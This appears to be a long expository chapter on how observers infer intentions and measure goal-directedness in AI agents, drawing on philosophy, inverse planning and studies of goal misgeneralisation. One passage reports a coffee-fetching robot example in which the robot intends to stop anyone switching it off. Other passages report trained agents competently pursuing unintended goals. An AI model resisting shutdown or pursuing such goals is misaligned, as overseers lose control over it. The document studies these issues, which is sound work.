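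The machine would converse as well as an intelligent person, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Even a fool could produce brilliant games this way. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. This rules out some ways of producing the behaviour, but it doesn't require all intelligent beings to work like humans.

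One objection is that the machine could never exist. Block considers an estimate that an hour's conversation could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which an example can refute even if it is possible only in principle. This reply works against a definition, but it does little against List's weaker position. If no real machine could converse sensibly without intelligence, then sensible conversation is still good evidence of intelligence.

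In small games, however, lookup tables exist in practice, and the corridor agent is one. Its table differs importantly from Block's because the agent filled it in through its own trials. Block says that he doesn't credit designers with the intelligence of every machine they build, and that a machine that could learn and solve problems might be intelligent in its own right. But his examples leave open whether a machine with a learned table still deserves any credit for intelligence once it has stopped learning.

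McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that people dismiss table-lookup programs too quickly because they look at the simple search routine and ignore the enormous table. McDermott imagines that scientists have a complete computational model of a human mind, and that an automatic process converts it step by step into a table to make it run faster. McDermott argues that anyone who thought the original program had mental states should grant them to the converted one. Block's machine could be such a table, so the fact that it uses lookup doesn't by itself rule out intelligence.

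A small version of this case can be built in the corridor. A programmer could record a model-based agent's choice in every state and then delete the model. The stored choices would produce exactly the same play, but only the original agent has a model that somebody could edit if the lock changed. If the original went left in order to open the door, whether the copy does too depends on the account of intention. Davidson's account seems to treat the missing model as a difference in intention, while Dennett's does not as long as the two agents remain equally predictable.

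### How readily people see intention

People usually see a goal in behaviour without analysing it first. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it purely as moving shapes, and nearly all the others told stories about people, with a bully, a fight and an escape.

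The students were right to see intentions behind the movements, but the intentions belonged to Heider and Simmel, who had arranged the movements for the film, and not to the triangles. A game character with scripted movements can mislead in the same way.

*Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) notes that even infants perceive one moving object as chasing another. In a 1995 experiment, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across, even though the straight path was new to them. Psychologists interpret longer looking as surprise. Other infants, who had first watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way, showed no such difference.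 Infants seem to expect an agent to take an efficient route to its goal, which is very close to Dennett's assumption of rationality.

Adults are more cautious about attributing intentions to robots than to triangles, at least when asked to choose an explanation. Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019) gave 106 people 35 short photo stories about the humanoid robot iCub. For each story, people moved a slider between a mechanical explanation, at 0, and one that referred to the robot's mind, at 100. The average was about 41, so people leaned towards the mechanical explanations but often chose the mental ones. The slider only measures which explanation people preferred, and someone could prefer "it wanted the ball" as a convenient way of talking without thinking that the robot wanted anything.

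People's answers also depend on which mental state they are asked about. Bryce Huebner (2010) found that students ascribed both beliefs and pains most strongly to humans, but were more willing to ascribe beliefs than pains to robots. Their answers varied widely, however. In a 2024 survey of 300 American adults, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that two-thirds thought ChatGPT might be conscious to some degree. Whether ChatGPT is conscious is a separate question from whether it has goals, and List treats agency and consciousness as independent.

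These findings show that an observer's strong impression of a goal is weak evidence that the goal exists, because people get similar impressions from shapes that certainly have no goals. The findings do not show that machines lack intentions.

### Inverse planning

A more careful observer can calculate how strongly the behaviour supports each possible goal. Planning goes from a goal to actions. Inverse planning works backwards, from the actions to the goals that would make them likely. It uses Bayes' rule:

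P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

The term on the left is how probable the goal is after the observer has seen the actions. P(goal) is how probable it was beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal is to act this way. P(actions) is the same for every goal and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To calculate P(actions | goal), the observer needs a model of how agents choose. In a common one, an agent takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of that action for the supposed goal and β measures how rational the agent is. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is high, it almost always takes the best action.

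In the corridor, suppose that β is 1 and the observer initially gives equal probability to three goals: opening the door, holding the key, and standing at the right-hand end with or without the key. Achieving any of them is worth 10, with the usual discount. If the agent's goal is to open the door, going left first is worth 7.29 and going right first is worth 5.90, so it goes left with probability 0.80. If its goal is to hold the key, the values are 10 and 8.1, and the probability is 0.87. If its goal is to stand at the right-hand end, the values are 7.29 and 9, and the probability is 0.15.

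| Supposed goal | Chance of first step left | Probability of goal after one step | Chance of all four steps | Probability of goal after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0.80 | 44% | 0.41 | 69% |
| Hold the key | 0.87 | 48% | 0.11 | 18% |
| Stand at the right-hand end | 0.15 | 8% | 0.08 | 13% |

After one step, the goal of holding the key explains the agent's behaviour slightly better than the alternatives. After the next three steps, opening the door is clearly the best explanation, because an agent that only wanted the key would have nothing left to gain and would wander, with a one-half chance of going right at each step.

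In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people reason like this. Participants watched a figure move through a simple maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. The ratings closely followed an inverse-planning model, particularly a version in which the figure could change its goal on the way.

The calculation makes the premise about prediction exact, but it can compare only the goals on the observer's list. A fourth goal, visiting the left-hand end and then the right-hand end, would predict every step as well as opening the door does. The observer's initial odds between these two goals would stay the same after four steps, or after a thousand runs in the same corridor, so the observer would have to move the key to tell them apart.

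### Why behaviour can't fix both the goal and the rationality

The table also depends on β, which the observer had to assume. If β were 3, the probability that the agent's goal is to open the door would rise to 87% after four steps. If β were 0, all three goals would stay at one third, because the agent would act at random and its actions would give no evidence of its goal.

The observer cannot estimate both the agent's goal and β from the behaviour, because different combinations of goal and rationality give exactly the same behaviour. Doubling the reward for the door doubles every value in the agent's table, and halving β cancels this out. An agent that cares a lot about the door but chooses carelessly therefore acts just like one that cares half as much and chooses more carefully.

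Much stranger combinations of goals and decision rules can produce the same behaviour. An agent might want the door to stay shut, so that opening it is worth −10, but be perfectly irrational and always take the worst action available. Every number in its table is the negative of the original, and it picks the lowest instead of the highest, so it still fetches the key and opens the door. A third agent could do the same without wanting anything, by following the rule "left without the key, right with it".

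In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this result. Any behaviour fits any goal, given a suitable account of how the agent turns goals into actions. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd combinations of goal and account are about as simple as the sensible ones. An observer therefore needs assumptions about the agent's rationality that can't be inferred from its behaviour alone.

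Dennett openly starts by assuming perfect rationality and relaxes the assumption when the predictions fail. Stephen Stich has objected that people often hold irrational beliefs and desires, which this method handles badly. Dennett accepts that there are such cases and says that when two interpretations do equally well, there may be no fact about which is right. A realist such as List could say that there is a fact, but that observing more behaviour of the same kind won't reveal it.

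We have some independent reason to assume that people are roughly rational, because we know ourselves what it is like to want something and try to get it. We can't assume that we have the same kind of support for a trained network. Its designers know which reward they used in training, but the agent may be pursuing something else.

### Two mistakes about game players

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won the first game of a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Just before the end, on its 44th move, Deep Blue moved a rook for no obvious reason. Frederic Friedel, who was helping Kasparov, later described how the team tried to explain the move. They found that the more natural move would have led to checkmate more than 20 moves later, and concluded that the computer must have seen this.

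Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, gave a different explanation to Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). A bug had prevented the program from selecting a move, so it fell back on choosing one at random. The designers had seen the fault in a test game earlier that year and thought they had fixed it.

Kasparov's team had good reason to take the intentional stance towards Deep Blue, which did search far ahead. But they didn't consider that the move might be a malfunction, so, in terms of Bayes' rule, no evidence could have raised the probability of that explanation. They also found the deep purpose only after seeing the move, much as one can find a purpose for the lectern. Silver suggests that the mistake unsettled Kasparov, who lost the second game by resigning in a position that he could have drawn. This is hard to establish, since Kasparov himself complained about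 other moves, which were played in the second game.

People can also misread a program's intentions for a whole game. Players of F.E.A.R., a 2005 shooting game, praised its enemy soldiers for working as a team, especially when one went round the side to surround the player. Jeff Orkin, who worked on the soldiers' AI, described it in a 2006 paper, *Three States and a Plan*. Each soldier has its own goals, such as killing an enemy, and a planner that searches for a sequence of actions to achieve them. A separate program groups nearby soldiers into squads and gives them simple orders, such as advancing or getting to cover, but it has no order for surrounding the player.

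Orkin explains that the manoeuvre begins when the player moves so that a soldier's cover no longer protects it. The squad program then orders the soldier to somewhere safer. If a wall blocks the direct way, the soldier takes a back route and comes out beside the player. The soldiers' speech strengthens the impression. A lone survivor may call for reinforcements, although the game cannot send any. The player meets more enemies later in the level anyway and assumes they came in answer to the call.

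The players were partly right. Each soldier has a stored goal and a plan for reaching it, which is more than the corridor agent has, and the squad program coordinates the soldiers a little. But the players were wrong to think the group planned to surround them. Assuming such a plan would predict the soldiers' movements fairly well as long as the safest cover happened to be behind the player. A room that also had good cover in front of the player would separate the two explanations, because only soldiers who meant to surround the player would still have a reason to go round the back.

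## Testing intention by changing the situation

Putting good cover in front of the player would be an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a situation to see what else changes. We also need an intervention in the corridor, because we cannot tell by watching whether an agent wants the door open or wants to visit the left-hand end and then the right-hand end. If we gave the agent the key before it set off, it would have a reason to go left only if it wanted to visit both ends.

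In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) based a definition of intention on this idea. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under a different action would make that action just as good for the agent. The definition concerns what Anscombe called a further intention. Applying it means, in effect, considering what the agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

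### Reasons and side effects

In Ward and colleagues' first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would be just as good for him, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Likewise, the man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance would still plant the bomb if the passengers were going to die anyway, so their deaths are a side effect. Ashton's requirements also treat such deaths as obliquely rather than directly intended. To hold him responsible for the deaths, a court would still need a separate rule for oblique intent, which Ward and colleagues leave out.

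This simple test can fail when someone acts for several reasons. Suppose Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 3 to her and the money is worth 5, so no single benefit would be enough to make her give, but all three together make donating worth 3 + 3 + 3 − 5, or 4. If somebody guaranteed only the help to other people, keeping the money would be worth 3, so she would still donate. By the simple test, she therefore didn't intend to help anyone, and the same reasoning rules out the other two benefits. But if somebody guaranteed any two of the benefits, keeping the money would be worth 6, and she would have no reason to donate. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together pass the test.

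Allowing sets of outcomes can let in unnecessary ones. Guaranteeing both the insurance money and the burnt car would stop Bob from lighting the fire, but so would guaranteeing the money alone. Ward and colleagues therefore require the set to be minimal, which means that no smaller set within it passes the test. The money passes alone, so the burnt car is excluded. Alice also gets signed up for the charity's newsletter, and this is excluded for the same reason.

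A second minimality condition excludes lucky outcomes. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes the signal fails to arrive, and a submarine picks a direction at random and hits a mine. The spy wanted this to happen but didn't cause it. The definition therefore fixes outcomes only in the settings that the test needs, where a setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out. Fixing the submarine's course in settings where the signal never arrived would change nothing for the spy, so the definition excludes those settings.

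### The formal condition

Ward and colleagues make this exact with a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has an equation that gives its value from the variables that point to it. Chance variables describe the world, a decision variable describes what the agent chooses, and utility variables describe how well the agent does. The diagram has no loops, and random inputs from outside it supply the settings. The model has only one decision, but this can be the choice of a whole policy, so the model can represent an agent that acts many times.

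Suppose the agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes some outcomes O in a setting if three conditions hold:

1. The variables in O belong to a set Y, and for each variable in Y there is a group of settings in which the test fixes its value. The actual setting is in the group for every variable in O.
2. For at least one alternative policy π̂, the expected utility of π is no higher than the expected utility of π̂ when the variables in Y take, in their chosen settings, the values that π would have given them.
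3. No smaller set Y, and no smaller group of settings, satisfies the second condition.

In the corridor, the agent's policy is to fetch the key and then open the door, which is worth 7.29. Suppose the alternative is to walk straight to the door and wait, which is worth 0 because the door stays locked. Suppose also that the key makes a sound when the agent picks it up. Nothing here is random, so there is only one setting to consider.

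| What somebody guarantees | Value of walking straight to the door | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | The agent has a reason to fetch the key |
| The sound of the key | 0 | Side effect |
| Holding the key after the first step | 9 | Intended |
| The door opening on the fourth step | 7.29 | Intended |

With the key in hand, the agent would reach the door on its second step and get 10 × 0.9 = 9, which is more than 7.29, so the agent intended to hold the key. Guaranteeing only the sound would leave the door locked. Guaranteeing both the key and the sound gives 9 again, but the key alone is enough, so the sound is still a side effect. If the door were going to open on the fourth step anyway, waiting beside it would be exactly as good as fetching the key, which is enough to meet the definition.

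Holding the key earns no reward, yet the agent intended it. Ward and colleagues regard this as a strength of the definition, because it meets Ashton's requirement that someone who intends a result also intends the necessary steps towards it. In their example, a robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off first, because it could skip any of these steps if somebody guaranteed the result.

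They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has arrows leading from its decision to the outcome and from there to its utility. In the corridor, arrows run from the choice of policy to the key, then to the door, and then to the reward. No arrow leads from the sound to the reward, so we can rule out the sound as an intended outcome without calculating anything. A complete path doesn't prove intention, since the numbers also matter. Tom Everitt and colleagues had used the same kind of path in 2021 to identify instrumental goals, which are things an agent would benefit from controlling as a means to something else.

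### What the definition changes

Most of the method comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They had already proposed fixing a variable at the value the agent's action would give it and checking whether another action became at least as good. They had also recognised the need for sets of outcomes and for minimality. But their test only identifies which variables an agent meant to affect. If a surgeon operates on a dying patient, the test identifies the patient's survival as something the surgeon meant to affect, but not whether the surgeon intended the patient to live or die. They therefore added a rule that the agent intends whichever possible value of the variable is best for the agent.

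The older rule gives the right answer for the surgeon, but Ward and colleagues show that it can go wrong when luck produces the best result. In their example, a program recommends addictive videos to keep a user watching. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest score, although the program can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the older rule, the program intends only the viewing that happens while the user sleeps, and not the ordinary viewing that was its reason for choosing addictive videos. Under the newer definition, which considers each setting separately, the program intends the ordinary viewing but not the viewing during sleep. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent intends an outcome only if, according to the agent's own model of the world, its decision actually causes that outcome.

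An old philosophical example shows why the reference to the agent's own model matters. Louis sets out to murder his uncle, gets so nervous on the way that he loses control of his car, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, so in his model, running the pedestrian over did nothing towards killing his uncle, and he didn't intend to do it.

Ignorance can't explain every case of this kind. Davidson's climber knows that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an action is intended only if the agent had at least two options, and that the climber had no alternative at that moment. This gets the case right, but someone has to decide whether he had an alternative before applying the mathematics, and Davidson's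 problem was how to decide that.

The choice of alternatives also matters in more ordinary cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both results, but if it is another job with the same pay that would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. This seems reasonable, because "why did you take that job?" can mean either "why work at all?" or "why this job and not the other?" But an agent's intentions then depend partly on what the observer compares its action with.

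### From beliefs to behaviour

An observer usually doesn't know a trained agent's utilities or causal model, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. An agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when someone fixes that outcome in the real environment, under the same minimality conditions as before.

The two definitions provably agree under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it chooses the best policy under every possible intervention. The second is that it keeps its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

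The proof relies on the fact that fixing outcomes at the values the original policy would have produced doesn't change how good that policy is. If the agent did not intend those outcomes, its original policy is still strictly better than the alternative, so an optimal agent won't switch. If it did intend them, the alternative is now at least as good. An optimal agent switches if the alternative is better, and the second assumption makes it switch if the two are tied. In the corridor example with the door, both policies are worth 7.29. An agent that broke ties the other way would fetch the key even though the door was going to open anyway, and the behavioural test would fail to detect its intention to open the door.

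The test gives sensible results for the corridor's Q-learner. If the agent starts with the key, it follows its table and goes right. If somebody plays the sound of the key instead, it still goes left, because the table has no entry for sounds. So it behaves as though it intended to hold the key and not to make the sound. But the table is the same in every case. If "policy" means the whole rule from states to actions, the agent never changes its policy, so strictly it intends nothing. Ward and colleagues avoid this result in practice by looking for a change in what the agent does.

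The Q-learner isn't robustly optimal either, since it would keep fetching the key for some time after somebody changed the lock. We therefore can't use the theorem to infer a belief-based intention from its behaviour, and it is doubtful that the Q-learner has any beliefs. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies R. A. Duff's legal definition to this problem. Under that definition, a person acts with intent if they want a result, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The reward could stand in for the desire. Training makes an action more likely if it tends to produce the result, and this could stand in for the belief. The paper acknowledges that this may stretch the word "belief" too far for an agent without a model.

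There is some support for using the behavioural test on more capable, versatile agents. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to reach goals that need long sequences of steps must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, even if it often fails, and that a procedure can extract this model from its policy. The theorem guarantees almost nothing about agents that only pursue one-step goals, and a small agent that only ever performs one task is a poor candidate for the test.

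### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known interventions on game-playing agents come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

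Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal other than the one training was meant to teach. It differs from an ordinary failure, where the agent gets stuck or dies. To distinguish the two precisely, they ask whether the agent's path is more probable if it is seeking a goal or if it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was seeking a goal, but only 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost. Goal misgeneralisation also requires the agent to score badly, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the original definition sets no threshold for a bad score.

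Ward and colleagues apply their test to these results and conclude that the agent did not intend to get the coin, because it still travelled to the end of the level when the coin was placed directly in front of it. They conclude that an agent trained with coins in many places did intend to get the coin, because it stopped heading for the end. This second conclusion needs care, because reaching the coin finishes the level, so the agent would have stopped there whatever it intended. Better evidence comes from agents that changed course to reach a coin somewhere else. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level in training was enough to make an agent go for coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels.

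The test can show that an agent didn't intend to get the coin without showing what it did intend. It might have been trying to reach the wall or just to go right. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of its network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic helps train the part that selects actions, so one might expect the two to agree. But the agent's actions suggest that its goal was to go right, while the critic's estimates suggest that its goal was to reach the wall.

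An agent's choice of target can also depend on features its designers never thought about. In a maze experiment, the same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Keys and chests

In CoinRun, the coin only happened to be at the end of the level. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the corridor, because one object is a means to the other. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests and earns reward only for opening chests. Each key opens one chest and is then used up. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. For the test, the researchers reversed the ratio.

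An agent that collected keys only to open chests would stop once it had enough. The trained agents instead picked up all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless and the detour delayed the reward. They seem to have learned to treat keys as a goal in themselves. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this happened because an agent comes across keys more often than it gets rewards, which makes keys easier to learn from.

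Another of their observations fits this description less well. The game shows the keys the agent already holds in the top right-hand corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. An agent that wanted to own as many keys as possible would have no reason to chase keys it already had. This agent seems instead to have been drawn to pictures of keys, a rule that worked well while keys were scarce. If so, training had never required it to treat useful and useless keys differently, and the keys were never a means that turned into an end. Starting the agent with a full set of keys would test more directly whether it intended to hold them.

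In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues examined how often training has to separate two goals. They rebuilt the keys-and-chests game as a grid in which most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and varied the share of levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents collected too many keys unless these unusual levels made up at least about 10% of the total. The threshold was similar in a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, but 1% was enough in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish. The 2% that worked well in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

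They also prove that training can still produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal if levels that separate the two goals are rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one level in 100 separates the goals. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score, it can end with that policy.

Their remedy is to train more often on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent that chases useless keys has high regret on levels where keys outnumber chests, so training should concentrate on those levels. Methods based on this idea usually helped, but in keys and chests, one did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best possible score from the best score so far. Agents rarely score well by chance where chests are scarce, so the method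 underestimated their regret. When the researchers calculated the best possible score exactly, their most advanced method worked at every share above zero that they tried.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids described in text. When a locked door blocked the way to the target, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time.

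So the model fetched the key mostly, but not entirely, to open the door. Arghal and colleagues suspect that its training had taught it to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instruction to reach the target. Something similar may have happened in keys and chests, except that this model was given the real goal in words. A yes-or-no definition of intention is hard to apply to a result like 17%.

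A program that learns goals by watching people can also confuse means with ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream and has to work out whether she likes vegetables or wants to be healthy. The paper shows that in some environments, mistaking the means for the end produces highly undesirable results.

### Whose model, and how many tests

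Ward and colleagues say that inferring intentions from behaviour requires the observer and the agent to share a causal model, which is a lot to ask. An observer who knew that the pedestrian was Louis's uncle, but not that Louis was unaware of this, would misjudge Louis's intention. The same difficulty arises with language models. Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4 by rewording its prompts, and a new wording may change how the model interprets the situation.

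Even perfect records of an agent's ordinary behaviour may not reveal its causal model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical program that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both. They construct two causal models that fit everything anyone has observed, including how each treatment affects blood pressure and the disease. If another drug then holds the patients' blood pressure at a fixed level, the program would choose the first treatment under one model and the second under the other. They also prove when an observer can at least rule out some choices, which is more likely if the new situation was common in the original data. We therefore learn something by handing an agent the key that we could not learn by watching it, but we may still not know what it would do if another part of the situation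 also changed.

Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the choice of variables, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with a runaway trolley heading for five people. Pulling a lever sends the trolley round a loop, where it hits one person and stops. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. They do intend the death if the model uses a single variable for both.

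The corridor has a similar problem if picking up the key earns a bonus of 2. Fetching the key and opening the door is then worth 9.29. If somebody guarantees that the door will open on the fourth step, walking straight there is worth 7.29, which isn't enough. If somebody guarantees the key and the bonus comes with it, walking straight to the door is worth 11. The key alone is enough, so no minimal set includes the door, and the agent apparently didn't intend to open it. Making the bonus a separate variable reverses this, even though the agent is the same. The bonus and the door together are worth 9.29 and neither is enough alone, so the agent intended both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same thing with a student who studies to get good grades and the job that they lead to.

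A full check also takes too much work in a large game. The number of possible sets doubles with every outcome, so 20 outcomes give more than a million sets, even before counting the settings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is manageable when only a few outcomes matter to the agent. For CoinRun, Ward and colleagues tested one outcome and concede that checking every minimal set was infeasible. Their result shows that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent to go to the end of the level, but it could still have been one of several reasons.

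*Checking Agent Intentions in Games* takes a narrower approach. Given the description of a game, a state and a move, its logical method checks whether the agent made the move in order to bring something about in the next state. In the corridor, the method could check whether the agent intended to pick up the key on the first step, but not whether it intended to open the door, which is three steps further on. The method also assumes that agents choose the actions most likely to achieve their intentions, so it can't show whether an agent can have intentions at all.

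The behavioural definition also has trouble with this. If somebody heats the room with an electric heater, a thermostat turns off the boiler. Its behaviour changes once the outcome is guaranteed, so by this test it intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may apply to any system that adapts to interventions. They say the definition is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent.

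## Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

Several researchers have proposed measures of goal-directedness that give a degree instead of a yes or no, which could distinguish a thermostat from someone who fetches a key to open a door. Each measure compares the agent's behaviour with a simple mechanism, random choice, the agent's own best effort, or the best and worst that any agent could do. The choice of comparison affects the score considerably.

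### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names a goal and allows for occasional mistakes in pursuing it. The observer gives the two equal odds at the start and then applies Bayes' rule:

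P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over every agent on the observer's list, and D is the same average over every device.

One test used a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The candidate devices reacted to their last move and to whatever was directly in front of them, which allows about 10¹⁴ sets of fixed reactions. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the odds strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent.

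On another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The odds that the triangle was an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1. This run was less efficient but produced higher odds because it was longer and simple reactions rarely lead to that balloon. The odds therefore measure how sure the observer should be that the triangle has one of the listed goals, not how well or single-mindedly it pursues that goal.

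The result also depends on which goals and devices the observer lists. Suppose that the only goal listed for the corridor agent is opening the door, and that the devices react only to whether they hold the key. After one trip to the door, Orseau and colleagues' formulas give a 62% probability that the Q-learner is an agent. After ten trips, the probability is 89%. The device description becomes less probable because it has two unknown reactions, while the agent description has only one unknown, the rate of mistakes. But if the observer replaced the devices with the single rule "left without the key, right with it", also with an unknown rate of mistakes, the probability would stay at 50% however many trips the Q-learner made.

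In theory, the observer could count every possible computer program as a device, instead of choosing devices by hand, and give shorter programs more weight. But a program can contain a general-purpose planner, so any agent can be rewritten as a device with a fixed increase in program length, and the distinction between agents and devices fades as evidence builds up. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising slow programs, but note that almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving goals less initial weight. They accept that the answer is relative to the observer.

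### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming it has a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random. Measuring this requires the agent's policy or a record of its behaviour, a utility function that represents the goal, and a way to run other policies in the same environment.

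For each level of success that is possible, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. Randomness here is entropy, and maximising it avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. In a game with well-defined states, these policies have the same general form as the choice model in inverse planning, where β measures how rational the agent is. The observer picks the β that predicts the agent best and calculates

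MEG = average of Σ [ ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n) ]

The sum is over the agent's decisions. For each decision, π_β(a) is the probability the best-fitting policy assigns to the action the agent took, and n is the number of options the agent had. The average is over the agent's actual behaviour.

In their simplest example, a mouse makes one move, left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A random guess gives each direction a probability of ½, and ln ½ is −0.693. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, the best-fitting policy predicts this with certainty. Since ln 1 is 0, the score is 0 − (−0.693), or 0.693. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy does too, and the average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.500. The score is then 0.193. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.)

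Because the observer fits β, doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.693, because a strongly negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance.

The highest possible score rises with the number of decisions. If the corridor agent has exactly four steps to open the door, only one route works, and taking it scores 4 × 0.693, or 2.77. If it has six steps, some wandering routes also work, so the same four steps score less. MacDermott and colleagues also found lower scores for easier goals in CliffWorld, a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that blows the agent towards the cliff. Optimal agents scored lower as the goal grew from one square to four, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming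 at it.

An observer who doesn't know the goal can search a class of utility functions and take the highest goal-directedness score. In CliffWorld, this score stayed high even when the goal covered many squares. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the full goal they were optimal for.

The search also needs limits, because any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly those actions. Measuring how far a language model aims at the text it writes would therefore tell us little. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals over states of the world. They also prove that if an agent's decisions affect an end only through some means, the agent scores at least as high for the means as for the end, so the score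 can't show which of the two the agent ultimately wants.

The measure also cannot distinguish a goal from a habit, since a fixed routine of one step left and three steps right scores the same 2.77 in the original corridor. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only the situations the agent encounters, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

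### Allowing for ability

An agent can perform badly because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it lacks the ability to reach it. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested chose optimal moves less often as the grids got larger and had more walls, although its instructions stayed the same. A measure based on performance alone would make the model look less goal-directed on the harder grids.

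Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent with what it could have achieved by making full use of its own abilities:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

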